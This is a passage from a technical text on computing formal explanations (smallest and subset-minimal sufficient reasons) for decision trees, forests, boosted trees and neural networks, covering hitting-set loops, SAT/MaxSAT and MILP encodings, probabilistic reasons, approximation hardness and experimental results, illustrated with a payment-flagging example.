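Listing all subset-minimal contrastive explanations takes polynomial time for a single tree, but a forest may have far too many to list. Takemura, Otani and Inoue (2026), in *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming*, tested forests of 100 trees of depth at most six, using 100 inputs from each of 20 datasets. PyXAI, a tool based on SAT solvers, listed all contrastive explanations within 100 seconds for only 42.6% of the inputs. A practical method for forests should therefore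 not need the complete list.

### Proposing, testing and learning from failures

The standard method collects contrastive explanations only as it needs them:

1. Start with an empty list of feature sets.
2. Find a smallest set h that shares a feature with every set in the list.
3. Test whether h is a sufficient reason. If it is, output h and stop.
4. If it is not, take a counterexample, which is an input that agrees with e on h but gets another class. Let C be the set of features on which it differs from e.
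5. Remove features from C one at a time, as long as the remaining set is still a contrastive explanation. Add the result to the list and go back to step 2.

A separate solver handles step 2, which is a hitting set problem. In step 3, a solver that reasons about the classifier searches for a counterexample, so a failed test produces one without further computation.

The first set h that passes the test is a smallest sufficient reason. Every set in the list is a contrastive explanation, so every sufficient reason hits all of them. Since h is a smallest set that does so, no sufficient reason has fewer features. The loop always ends because there are only finitely many feature sets and no set is added to the list twice. Each added set has no feature in common with h, whereas h hits every set already in the list.

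For the payment with six zeros, the loop can run as follows.

| Round | Proposed set | Counterexample (features set to 1) | Added to the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | empty set | N, F, T, L | {N, F} |
| 2 | {N} | M, R | {M, R} |
| 3 | {N, M} | none | – |

In the first round, the counterexample differs from the payment on four features. It stays flagged when L and T are set back to 0, but not when F or N is also set back, so {N, F} remains. The loop finds {N, M} after testing three of the 22 sets with at most two features. The reductions take another six evaluations of the classifier. With less lucky proposals, such as {F} in the second round, the loop can need four tests, which is the maximum.

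Step 5 is optional, but it makes the list more effective. Any set that hits {N, F} also hits {N, F, T, L}, but a set can hit {N, F, T, L} without hitting {N, F}, so the smaller set rules out more proposals.

The loop comes from logic-based abduction. *Propositional Abduction with Implicit Hitting Sets* (2016) presents a version that makes one solver call per proposed set, where an earlier method made two, and that can save exponentially many calls. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) adapted the loop to classifiers. A July 2026 survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, still describes hitting-set optimization as the way to find smallest reasons.

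### When the loop needs millions of rounds

The loop never tests the same set twice or tests a set larger than a smallest reason. If a smallest reason has s features, the loop therefore tests at most as many sets as there are sets with up to s features, as in the exhaustive search. If step 5 always reduces C to a subset-minimal contrastive explanation, the number of tests is also at most one more than the number of these explanations. A decision tree with m leaves of the other class then needs at most m+1 tests.

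For other classifiers, the loop can need millions of tests. Suppose a classifier flags a payment if at least 96 of 100 warnings apply, and we want to explain why it does not flag a payment with no warnings. Any five features form a smallest reason, because fixing them at 0 leaves only 95 warnings that could apply. Before the loop proposes a set of five, its list must rule out every set of four. Each set of four leaves 96 features free, and the only contrastive explanation among them is all 96. The loop therefore needs a separate counterexample for each of the 3,921,225 sets of four. An exhaustive search would reject 4,087,976 sets before reaching size five, so the loop saves almost nothing. This classifier is a perceptron, so ranking its features finds a smallest reason after six tests.

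The hitting set problem in step 2 is itself NP-hard, and it grows with every round. In the example, the solver would eventually have to handle almost four million sets.

### Encoding decision trees

A decision tree does not need the loop, since its family of sets is available from the start. Audemard and colleagues pass it to a solver for partial MaxSAT. Such a problem has hard clauses, which a solution must satisfy, and soft clauses, of which it should satisfy as many as possible. The encoding has one variable per feature, which is true if the reason includes the feature. For the payment, with lower-case letters for these variables, the clauses are:

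- hard: (n or f), (n or t), (n or l), (m or r), (n or m or r)
- soft: (not n), (not f), (not t), (not l), (not m), (not r)

Each hard clause makes one leaf labelled "flag" unreachable, and leaving out a feature satisfies that feature's soft clause. The best solutions violate two soft clauses, so they keep two features, either {N, M} or {N, R}.

One can easily bound the size of a reason by adding a constraint that at most k of the variables are true and using an ordinary SAT solver to check whether a solution exists. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) describes using either MaxSAT or repeated SAT calls with different values of k. For a tree that recognizes the digit 1, the running time grew linearly with the size of the smallest reason.

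To list several smallest reasons, Audemard and colleagues add a clause that excludes the reason just found and a constraint that keeps the size the same, then call the solver again.

### Encoding forests and neural networks

A SAT solver can run the sufficiency test in step 3 for a random forest. In the encoding by Audemard and colleagues, each tree gets a variable that may be true only if the tree votes for the other class. Another constraint requires more than half of these variables to be true. With the features in A fixed at their values in e, the formula has a solution exactly when a counterexample exists.

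The payment rule, for example, has three trees. The first flags a payment if N and a warning hold, the second flags it if M and R hold, and the third always flags it. Fixing only N at 0 prevents the first tree from voting to flag, but the solver can set M and R to 1 and get two votes from the others. If M is also fixed at 0, only the third tree can vote to flag, so the formula has no solution and {N, M} is a sufficient reason.

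*On Explaining Random Forests with SAT* (2021) first encoded forests for SMT solvers, which combine logic with theories such as arithmetic. It then developed a purely propositional encoding that SAT solvers can use directly.

In boosted trees, the leaves contribute numerical scores instead of votes. Here MaxSAT tests whether a set A is a sufficient reason, rather than minimizing its size. The hard clauses describe the paths through the trees, and the leaf scores become the weights of soft clauses. The solver finds the input that agrees with e on A and gives another class the greatest advantage. If this input still keeps the original class, A is a sufficient reason.

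Ignatiev and colleagues encoded neural networks for mixed integer linear programming (MILP), a method for solving linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a ReLU unit, which outputs max(0, v) for a weighted sum v, the encoding writes v = y − s, where y and s are at least 0, and uses a yes/no variable to force one of them to be 0. This makes y the unit's output. For example, if v = 3, then y = 3 and s = 0; if v = −3, then y = 0 and s = 3. The encoding can leave out the final normalization of the outputs into probabilities, because it does not change which class scores highest.

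For forests, we can also avoid the loop by accepting a longer reason. Audemard and colleagues define a majoritary reason as one that guarantees the votes of a particular majority of the trees. It is always sufficient, but it may include unnecessary features. For example, consider a forest of three trees, where the first votes for class 1 if x=1 and a=1, the second if x=1 and a=0, and the third always. For the input with x=1 and a=1, {x} is a sufficient reason because the third tree and one of the first two will vote for class 1 whatever the value of a. But which of the first two does so depends on a, so the majoritary reason is {x, a}. Finding a smallest majoritary reason is only NP-complete, and it can be expressed as a single MaxSAT problem.

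### Experiments with trees, networks and ensembles

MaxSAT works very well for single decision trees. Audemard and colleagues used it on trees for 90 datasets, some with more than 10,000 nodes. The median time to list all smallest reasons exceeded one second on only two datasets. On three datasets, 24 of 3,000 inputs had more reasons than the limit of 10,000. The method also handled the trees for census income, where finding a smallest reason by exhaustive search is far from feasible.

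Neural networks are harder. Ignatiev and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons on 12 datasets with 9 to 32 features. They set a limit of 1,800 seconds per dataset, covering all its inputs. With a MILP solver, the loop finished on nine datasets. The table gives averages per input for five of them.

| Dataset | Features | Size, subset-minimal | Size, smallest | Seconds, subset-minimal | Seconds, smallest |
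|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass types (glass) | 9 | 7.8 | 7.7 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Heart disease (cleve) | 13 | 8.6 | 7.9 | 0.32 | 5.14 |
| Congressional votes | 16 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Hepatitis | 19 | 11.4 | 9.4 | 0.06 | 2.89 |
| Heart scans (spect) | 22 | 7.3 | 6.4 | 0.07 | 0.67 |

On the hepatitis data, which have 19 features, the loop can be much faster than an exhaustive search. Finding a subset-minimal reason takes one test per feature and took 0.06 seconds, or about three milliseconds per test. If a smallest reason has ten features, an exhaustive search has to reject all 262,144 smaller sets, which would take about 14 minutes at this rate. The loop took 2.89 seconds on average and 22 seconds at most.

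The three failures do not show that the problem was too hard to solve, because the datasets had between 164 and 691 inputs and the limit allowed only about 3 to 11 seconds per input. For networks that distinguish two handwritten digits, however, the loop did not find a smallest reason for a single image within an hour. Even the subset-minimal reasons included 64% of the 784 pixels on average.

Ignatiev and colleagues (2020) used the duality to list all subset-minimal reasons, which include all the smallest ones, for boosted trees. The models had 50 trees of depth three per class. Across six datasets, the average number of solver calls per input ranged from 16 to 748, and the average time from 0.1 to 17 seconds. The slowest input, from German credit data, took 193 seconds.

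In 3,750 attempts by Audemard and colleagues, the solvers almost never found a smallest sufficient reason for a random forest's decision. The individual tests were probably not the main obstacle, because the same solvers quickly found subset-minimal reasons on the datasets reported in detail. For images of the digits 4 and 9 and a forest of 85 trees, even smallest majoritary reasons took too long to find. But within ten seconds, a MaxSAT solver that reports its best solution so far found majoritary reasons much smaller than the subset-minimal sufficient reasons.

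Recent experiments have mostly addressed easier tasks than finding smallest reasons. In the 2026 comparison by Takemura and colleagues, PyXAI found a subset-minimal reason for every forest input within 100 seconds. Their own method uses answer set programming, in which the user writes logical rules and a solver computes the solutions. It succeeded for 57.7% of the inputs, partly because expanding the rules into all their combinations uses too much memory. Answer set programming did better at finding a single contrastive explanation, succeeding for 100% of the inputs compared with 60.8% for PyXAI.

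*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) reports experiments on 21 datasets with boosted trees and with neural networks that have hidden layers of 16 and 8 neurons. The sufficient reasons averaged 9.0 features, with a median of eight. The paper also extends the MaxSAT method to list all the smallest contrastive explanations for a tree ensemble. Adding these to the loop's list at the start would save the rounds needed to discover them.

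### Asking for a smallest reason in a query language

Each kind of explanation so far has needed its own encoding. In *EXPLAINER*, Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026) propose a query language in which users describe the explanation they want as a logical formula. Formulas can state that a partial assignment forces a class, is part of another assignment, or sets no more features than another.

The size comparison is essential. The older language FOIL lacks it, and Arenas and colleagues prove that FOIL cannot express "smallest sufficient reason" even for decision trees. Their proof uses a classifier with two groups of features that assigns class 1 if all the features in at least one group are 1. For the input of all ones, each group is a subset-minimal reason, and the smaller group is the smallest reason. For any given FOIL formula, there are groups large enough that the formula cannot distinguish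 two groups of equal size from two whose sizes differ by one.

In the new language, checking whether a set is a smallest reason takes a fixed number of SAT calls if the sufficiency test takes polynomial time. One tests the set, then uses a solver to check whether a smaller sufficient reason exists. Computing explanations in a related language takes a polynomial number of calls. These guarantees cover decision trees and certain circuits, but not random forests or neural networks, for which the sufficiency test is coNP-complete. The results are theoretical, and the speed of such queries on trained models has not yet been measured.

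### Choosing between enumeration and a solver

Exhaustive search is better when there are few features, k is small and each test is fast. With 20 features and k = 5, testing all 21,700 sets of at most five features on a small decision tree takes about 0.02 seconds, so setting up a solver would take more effort than it saves. Exhaustive search also has a predictable running time and is easy to divide among processors, whereas each round of the solver loop depends on the previous one.

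Exhaustive search also has an advantage when someone needs all sufficient reasons of size k and there are many of them. The example with 100 warnings has about 75 million smallest reasons. The loop would need at least one more round for each, with a growing list of reasons to exclude, while an exhaustive search records every set that passes.

A solver is better when there are too many sets to try, as with the trees for census income, or when each test is slow. If the tests are slow but there are few enough sets to go through, the loop works without a hitting-set solver. It goes through the sets in order of size, skips any set that shares no feature with some set in the list, and tests the rest. With 13 features there are only 8,192 sets, so checking them against the list takes a fraction of a second. In the heart-disease experiment by Refaeli and colleagues, each skipped test would have saved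 about half a minute.

With a size bound k, the loop stops and returns "no" as soon as the proposed set has more than k features. This is correct because every sufficient reason is at least as large as the proposed set. For the payment and k = 1, the loop stops after two tests, because no single feature hits both {N, F} and {M, R}. An exhaustive search would test the empty set and all six single features. In general, k+1 contrastive explanations, no two of which share a feature, prove that no sufficient reason has k or fewer features.

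If the loop runs out of time, the size of the last proposed set is still a lower bound on the size of every sufficient reason. As with exhaustive search, the loop can stop early once this bound reaches the size of a subset-minimal reason computed beforehand.

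## What is gained by giving up exact minimality or certainty

The exhaustive search and the solver methods look for a reason that guarantees the decision with the fewest possible features. If we no longer require the fewest features, the search takes far less computation, and on trained trees the reasons are hardly longer. Giving up the guarantee can make the reasons shorter, but good ones are often harder to find.

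### Removing one feature at a time

The standard way to find a subset-minimal reason is deletion, the procedure described earlier that starts with all n features and tries to remove each one in turn. If removing a feature leaves an insufficient set, every subset of that set is also insufficient, so the procedure never has to reconsider a feature it has kept and needs only one pass. With 100 features and a tenth of a second per solver call, its n tests take ten seconds, while testing every set of at most five features would take 92 days. Izza and colleagues trace the procedure back at least to work by Valiant.

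If the reason is short, removing many features at once saves tests. A binary search through the features in a fixed order finds the first one that has to stay, and the procedure continues from there. For a 784-pixel image and a ten-pixel reason, this takes about 100 tests.

For the payment with six zeros, the order of removal decides whether the reason has two features or four. If deletion tries N before all three warnings, it removes N and ends with four features. Otherwise it removes a warning first, and N then has to stay to exclude new accounts with that warning, which leaves two features. N comes before all three warnings in a quarter of all orders, so a random order finds a smallest reason three times out of four.

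The gap between a subset-minimal reason and the smallest one can be much larger. Suppose a classifier flags a payment if the account is new (N) and at least one of n−1 warnings holds. When the account is not new and no warning holds, {N} is a sufficient reason for not flagging the payment, but a procedure that tries removing N first returns all n−1 warnings. No larger gap is possible when the smallest reason has one feature, because if a subset-minimal reason contains all n features, every feature is necessary and no smaller reason exists.

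Random orders do not always help. Suppose there are ten separate groups of ten warnings, and the classifier flags a new account only if every warning in at least one group holds. {N} is again sufficient for the payment with only zeros. But deletion keeps N only if it has already tried removing every warning in some group, which happens in about a quarter of random orders. In the other orders, it returns ten warnings, one from each group.

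In the experiments with trained trees and small networks described earlier, the typical gap was much smaller.

### Coming within a factor of the smallest size

For a single decision tree, we can limit the gap in advance by using the sets of features given by the leaves of the other class. The sufficient reasons are the hitting sets of this family. The greedy method repeatedly picks the feature that occurs in the most sets not yet hit. For the payment, it picks N, which occurs in three of the four non-redundant sets, and then M or R.

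Suppose the family has m sets and a smallest reason has s features. At each step, these s features together hit all the remaining sets, so one of them hits at least 1/s of those sets. The greedy choice hits at least as many. After t steps, at most m · (1 − 1/s)^t sets remain. This is less than one when t reaches s · ln m, so the greedy reason has at most s · ln m features, rounded up. With 500 leaves of the other class, this bound is about 6.2 times the smallest size.

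The following family of 14 sets shows how the method can miss a smallest reason. Each set also contains one feature that no other set contains, so no set is redundant.

| Feature | Sets that contain it |
|---|---|
| A | 1 to 7 |
| B | 8 to 14 |
| C | 1 to 4 and 8 to 11 |
| D | 5, 6, 12 and 13 |
| E | 7 and 14 |

A and B together hit every set. The greedy method starts with C, which hits eight sets. Of the remaining six, D hits four while A and B hit three each, so the method picks D and then E. In a family of 2,046 sets with the same pattern, it picks ten features when two are enough.

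Letting the running time grow arbitrarily fast with k does not remove the approximation factor's dependence on m. Unless FPT and W[1] are equal, the 2017 result on approximating dominating set also rules out any fixed-parameter algorithm for trees that achieves a factor depending only on k. The greedy bound is consistent with this because its factor depends on the size of the tree.

For random forests and neural networks, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a sufficient reason within any factor of the smallest size unless P = NP. If the classifier is constant, the smallest reason has zero features, and any multiple of zero is zero. The algorithm would therefore have to return the empty set exactly when the classifier is constant, and deciding whether it is constant is coNP-hard.

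The strong negative results about approximation for trees concern reasons that hold only with some probability, so they do not contradict the greedy bound.

### Reasons that hold with high probability

A set A of features is a probabilistic sufficient reason for an input e with threshold δ if the classifier gives the class of e with probability at least δ when the features in A keep their values from e and the others are random. Most results below assume that each binary feature outside A is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the others. When δ = 1, a probabilistic sufficient reason is an ordinary sufficient reason. The table below shows some of these probabilities for the payment with six zeros.

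| Features fixed at 0 | Probability that the payment stays unflagged |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| M | 56% |
| N | 75% |
| F, T, L | 75% |
| N, M | 100% |

With a threshold of 75%, {N} is enough, so the explanation has one feature instead of two.

This percentage depends on the assumed distribution. If only one in 1,000 real payments from old accounts has both a mismatched address and repeated attempts, fixing N at 0 preserves the decision for 99.9% of them. For other classifiers, fixing the chosen features may preserve the decision less often for real inputs than for random ones.

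Probabilistic reasons for opposite decisions can also apply to the same input. "The account is old" is a reason, at a 75% threshold, for not flagging a payment, and "the address mismatches and there were repeated attempts" is a reason that guarantees flagging. A payment from an old account can match both.

Fixing another feature can lower the probability. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* gives an example with three features, all equal to 1 in the input. The tree assigns class 1 unless exactly two features are 1.

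| Number of features fixed at 1 | Matching inputs | Of these, in class 1 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 5 | 62.5% |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

With a threshold of 62.5%, deletion starts with all three features and cannot remove any, because removing one lowers the probability to 50%. It returns all three features although the empty set meets the threshold. Izza and colleagues call such a result locally minimal, meaning that no single feature can be removed but a much smaller subset may still meet the threshold.

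The same paper proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm finds subset-minimal probabilistic reasons for decision trees when the user can choose the threshold. Finding a smallest one is hard for every fixed threshold above 0. These results answered two questions that Izza and colleagues had left open.

Monotone trees are one exception, since one can find a subset-minimal probabilistic reason for them in polynomial time. If the input has class 1, fixing a feature at 0 can only lower the probability of class 1, and fixing it at 1 can only raise it. One can therefore remove all features with value 0 and then apply the usual deletion procedure to the rest.

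Smallest reasons are also easy to find in trees with a small split number, which limits how many features any subtree shares with the rest of the tree. In the payments tree, the split number is two because only M and R occur on both sides of the root.

### Searching by counting or sampling

Size-bounded search still finds a smallest probabilistic reason, because it tries every set in order of size and does not infer anything about one set from another. It only needs a way to calculate the probability for each set.

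For a decision tree, we can compute the probability that the decision stays the same in one pass through the tree. After we delete the branches that contradict the fixed values, the probability of reaching each remaining leaf is (1/2)^d, where d is the number of free features on its path. We then add up the probabilities of the leaves with the class of e. If we fix N at 0 in the payments tree, two "do not flag" leaves remain. The path to one tests M, and the path to the other tests M and R, so the total is 1/2 + 1/4 = 75%. For each fixed k, the search takes polynomial time.

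Some shortcuts no longer work without certainty. Testing only the sets with exactly k features can miss a smaller reason, because adding features to it may lower the probability. The solver loop based on hitting sets also fails, because a single counterexample no longer rules out a set.

For perceptrons, giving up certainty makes the test harder, because it requires counting inputs instead of checking only the worst case, and this counting is #P-complete. Izza and colleagues show that this difficulty is unavoidable even for locally minimal reasons. We can find the exact number of inputs in each class by binary search, asking at each step whether the empty set meets a given threshold. For the payments, six questions are enough to find that 27 of the 64 are unflagged.

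*The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2019) studies Boolean circuits, which neural networks can simulate. It shows that deciding whether a reason with at most k features exists is NP^PP-complete when the threshold is at least 50% and below 100%. NP^PP contains the problems that would be in NP if the algorithm checking the certificate could also compare a count of solutions with a given number in a single step.

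However, they point out that the counting is hard only if one must distinguish probabilities extremely close to the threshold δ. If we allow either answer for sets with probabilities between δ − γ and δ, we can try random values for the free features and accept a set if the decision stays the same in at least a fraction δ − γ/2 of the trials. With r trials, the chance of a wrong answer is at most e^(−rγ²/2). For γ = 0.05, 879 trials reduce this bound to one third.

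A search over many sets needs more trials per set to keep the total chance of error small. With 100 features, k = 3 and γ = 0.05, about 12,000 trials for each of the 166,751 sets keep that chance below 5%. At a million evaluations a second, the search takes about 33 minutes. With at least 95% probability, any set it returns meets the threshold to within five percentage points, and no smaller set meets it fully.

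Testing random inputs works for any classifier that is fast to evaluate, including networks and forests for which the exact search is infeasible even at k = 0. A few hundred inputs show whether exceptions are common but cannot rule out rare ones.

### Why approximation becomes harder

If k is not small, even a rough approximation is hard to compute. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm for circuits with n features can approximate the smallest size to within a factor of n^(1−α), for any α > 0 and any threshold strictly between 0 and 100%. Returning all n features already achieves a factor of n. The result holds even if the algorithm may give any answer for probabilities close to the threshold.

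Their proof turns a logical formula into a classifier:

1. Replace each variable of the formula with a block of features, and treat the variable as true only if the whole block is 1.
2. Add a long list of extra features.
3. Assign class 1 if the formula comes out true or if every feature in the list is 1.
4. Ask for a reason for the input with only ones.

If some assignment satisfies the formula, fixing the blocks of its true variables is enough, because each of the other blocks almost certainly contains a 0 and so counts as false. If no assignment satisfies the formula, only the list can produce class 1, so a reason has to include nearly all of it. For a formula with ten variables and a threshold of 90%, blocks of seven features are enough. With a list of 10,002 features, the smallest reason then has either at most 70 features or more than 10,000. The argument fails at a threshold of 100%,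 because an unfixed block could consist only of ones.

This proof does not work for decision trees, whose satisfiability is easy to decide. Kozachinskiy (2023), in *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees*, starts instead from the problem of choosing elements so that each set in a family contains exactly one of them. For every ε > 0, the theorem says that no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish two cases for a tree with n features:

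- at most n^ε features preserve the decision with probability 1 − ε
- no set with fewer than n − n^ε features preserves it even with probability ε

With 10,000 features and ε = 1/4, this is the difference between ten features being enough to preserve the decision with a probability of 75% and at least 9,990 features being needed to reach 25%.

The tree in the proof has quasi-polynomial size, meaning the exponent grows with the logarithm of the formula's length. Kozachinskiy therefore has to assume that satisfiability has no quasi-polynomial algorithm, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. Koriche and Bounia cite the result as NP-hardness, which is slightly more than the proof shows.

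### How much shorter the reasons become

For trained trees, the reduction in length varies widely. The table shows the average number of features in the smallest reasons that Izza and colleagues found for five of their seven datasets.

| Dataset | Certain | At least 95% | At least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam e-mail | 7.4 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Chess endgames | 4.8 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Census income | 6.8 | 6.2 | 5.6 |
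| Texture | 6.2 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Letters | 8.2 | 8.0 | 7.7 |

The average fell by at most 0.4 features on the other two datasets. The spam results show that some long reasons mostly exclude rare exceptions. Giving up certainty gains almost nothing for the letters.

Deletion did almost as well as an exact solver on these trees. Its reasons were at most 0.2 features longer on average, and at least 96% of them were subset-minimal. It took about a hundredth of a second or less per input on average, compared with up to 18 seconds for the solver. Izza and colleagues helped deletion by starting with the features whose removal lowers the probability least. The problem in the three-feature example seems to be rare in practice.

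They also used exact counting to check the heuristic tool Anchor, set to 95% precision. When Anchor sampled from the same uniform distribution, its actual average precision ranged from 32% to 97%.

Naive Bayes classifiers often have longer certain reasons, which leaves more room to shorten them. These classifiers add up one weight per feature, as perceptrons do, so exact counting is hard in general. Izza and colleagues rounded the weights to three decimal places so they could count with a table of partial sums. On two mushroom datasets, the certain reasons had 10.3 and 10.7 features on average. With a threshold of 95% and a target of seven features, deletion reduced the averages to 5.3 and 5.1.

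### Averaging over all inputs

The average relevance of a set K is the probability that the classifier gives two inputs the same class when we draw the first at random and the second at random from the inputs that agree with the first on K. This measures how well K determines the classifier's decisions in general, rather than one particular decision.

Adding a feature to K never lowers the average relevance. If a share q of the inputs that agree on K are in class 1, two random members of that group get the same class with probability q² + (1 − q)². Fixing another feature splits the group into parts whose shares average q. Because the probability is a convex function of q, its average over the parts is at least as high as its value for the whole group. The relevance for a single input can still fall if the input lands in a part where its class is less common.

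In the three-feature example, fixing one feature lowers the probability for the input with three ones from 62.5% to 50%, but raises the average relevance from 53.1% to 56.3%. The average rises to 62.5% with two features fixed and 100% with all three.

*Unifying Formal Explanations* uses this property to show that deletion again finds a subset-minimal set. Deletion runs in polynomial time whenever the average relevance can be calculated in polynomial time, as it can for decision trees with independent features, and for any fast classifier if the inputs come from a fixed dataset.

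The gains in the example (3.1, 6.3 and 37.5 percentage points) also increase with each feature. If the features are independent, a feature always adds at least as much to a larger set as to a smaller one, a property called supermodularity. Greedy selection starts with the empty set and repeatedly adds the feature that raises the average relevance most. For networks and tree ensembles on a fixed dataset with independent features, the paper derives an approximation guarantee for this method. The approximation factor depends on how much a feature's contribution changes as other features are added. For a single decision, no bounded factor is possible unless P = NP, even if the dataset has only one row.

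Koriche and Bounia object that a dataset contains a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so a set that fits it may not account for how features interact on other inputs. Greedy selection also has trouble when features help only in combination. For example, if the class depends on whether the number of 1s among three particular features is even or odd, fixing one or two of them gives no information about the class, so greedy selection has no basis for choosing them.

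### The spectral algorithm

Koriche and Bounia avoid this problem by measuring the effect of combinations directly. They label the classes +1 and −1 and write the classifier as a weighted sum of functions. For uniformly random binary features, each feature set has one function, which equals +1 if an even number of the features in the set are 1, and −1 otherwise. The squared weights add up to 1, and the average relevance of K is (1 + W)/2, where W is the sum of the squared weights for all subsets of K.

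In the three-feature example, the squared weight is 9/16 for the set of all three features and 1/16 for each of the seven other sets, including the empty one. A set of two features has four subsets, so W is 4/16 and the average relevance is 62.5%, as before.

The algorithm has three steps:

1. Find the large weights by querying the classifier on chosen inputs. The algorithm goes through the features one at a time and continues only with partial combinations that have enough total squared weight. Because all squared weights add up to 1, only a limited number can qualify at each stage.
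2. Discard every feature that has little total weight in combinations of at most k features. The number that remain has a limit that depends on k and the desired accuracy, but not on n.
3. Try every set of at most k remaining features and return the one with the highest estimated relevance.

The last step is a size-bounded search on a shortened list. With high probability, the result's average relevance is within ε of the best for its size. The running time is polynomial in n and (ck/ε)^k, where c is the largest number of values a feature can take. The problem is therefore fixed-parameter tractable in k, c and 1/ε, even for a black-box classifier. This does not conflict with the W[2]-hardness of finding smallest sufficient reasons, because the algorithm may fall short of the best average by up to ε and gives no guarantee for any single decision.

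The features must be independent, and every value must have a positive probability. Koriche and Bounia consider independence reasonable for many tabular datasets but acknowledge that real data have more complex dependencies. Income and debt, for example, are rarely independent in loan applications.

They compared the spectral algorithm with greedy selection on neural networks trained on nine datasets with 8 to 20 binary features. On the five datasets they report in detail, the spectral algorithm found the best set in 138 of 150 runs, compared with 110 for greedy selection. But greedy selection's relevance was never more than 1.8 percentage points below the best, and it took a fraction of a second, while the spectral algorithm took 4 to 41 minutes at k = 5. The spectral algorithm had a clearer advantage on artificial classifiers with hidden even-or-odd rules, where it succeeded in all 130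 runs. Greedy selection succeeded in seven of the 120 runs with rules of at least two features.

These runs used a hundredth of the samples the theorem requires and a tolerance of ε = 0.35. Since the average relevance with two classes is never below 50%, a guarantee of coming within 35 percentage points of the best is weak, and the good results are mainly experimental evidence. The algorithm was also unnecessary at this scale, because 20 binary features allow only about a million inputs, while a run with 20 features and k = 5 makes about 35 billion queries by the paper's formula. With around 60 features, where trying every input is impossible, runs took several hours and no feature passed the second step.

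### What the recipient of a decision loses

For the payment rule, with all 64 payments equally likely, the best pair of features is {N, M}, tied with {N, R}. Its relevance averages 79% but varies widely between customers.

| Account | Address | Share of matching payments flagged | Probability that two matching payments get the same decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Matches | 0% | 100% |
| Old | Mismatches | 50% | 50% |
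| New | Matches | 88% | 78% |
| New | Mismatches | 94% | 88% |

An auditor can use {N, M} to see which features matter most to the classifier as a whole. A customer whose payment was flagged learns much less from it. Suppose the account is old, the address does not match, and there were repeated attempts. Half of the payments that match this one on N and M go through, so the two features do not explain the decision. The set also omits the repeated attempts, without which the classifier would not have flagged the payment.
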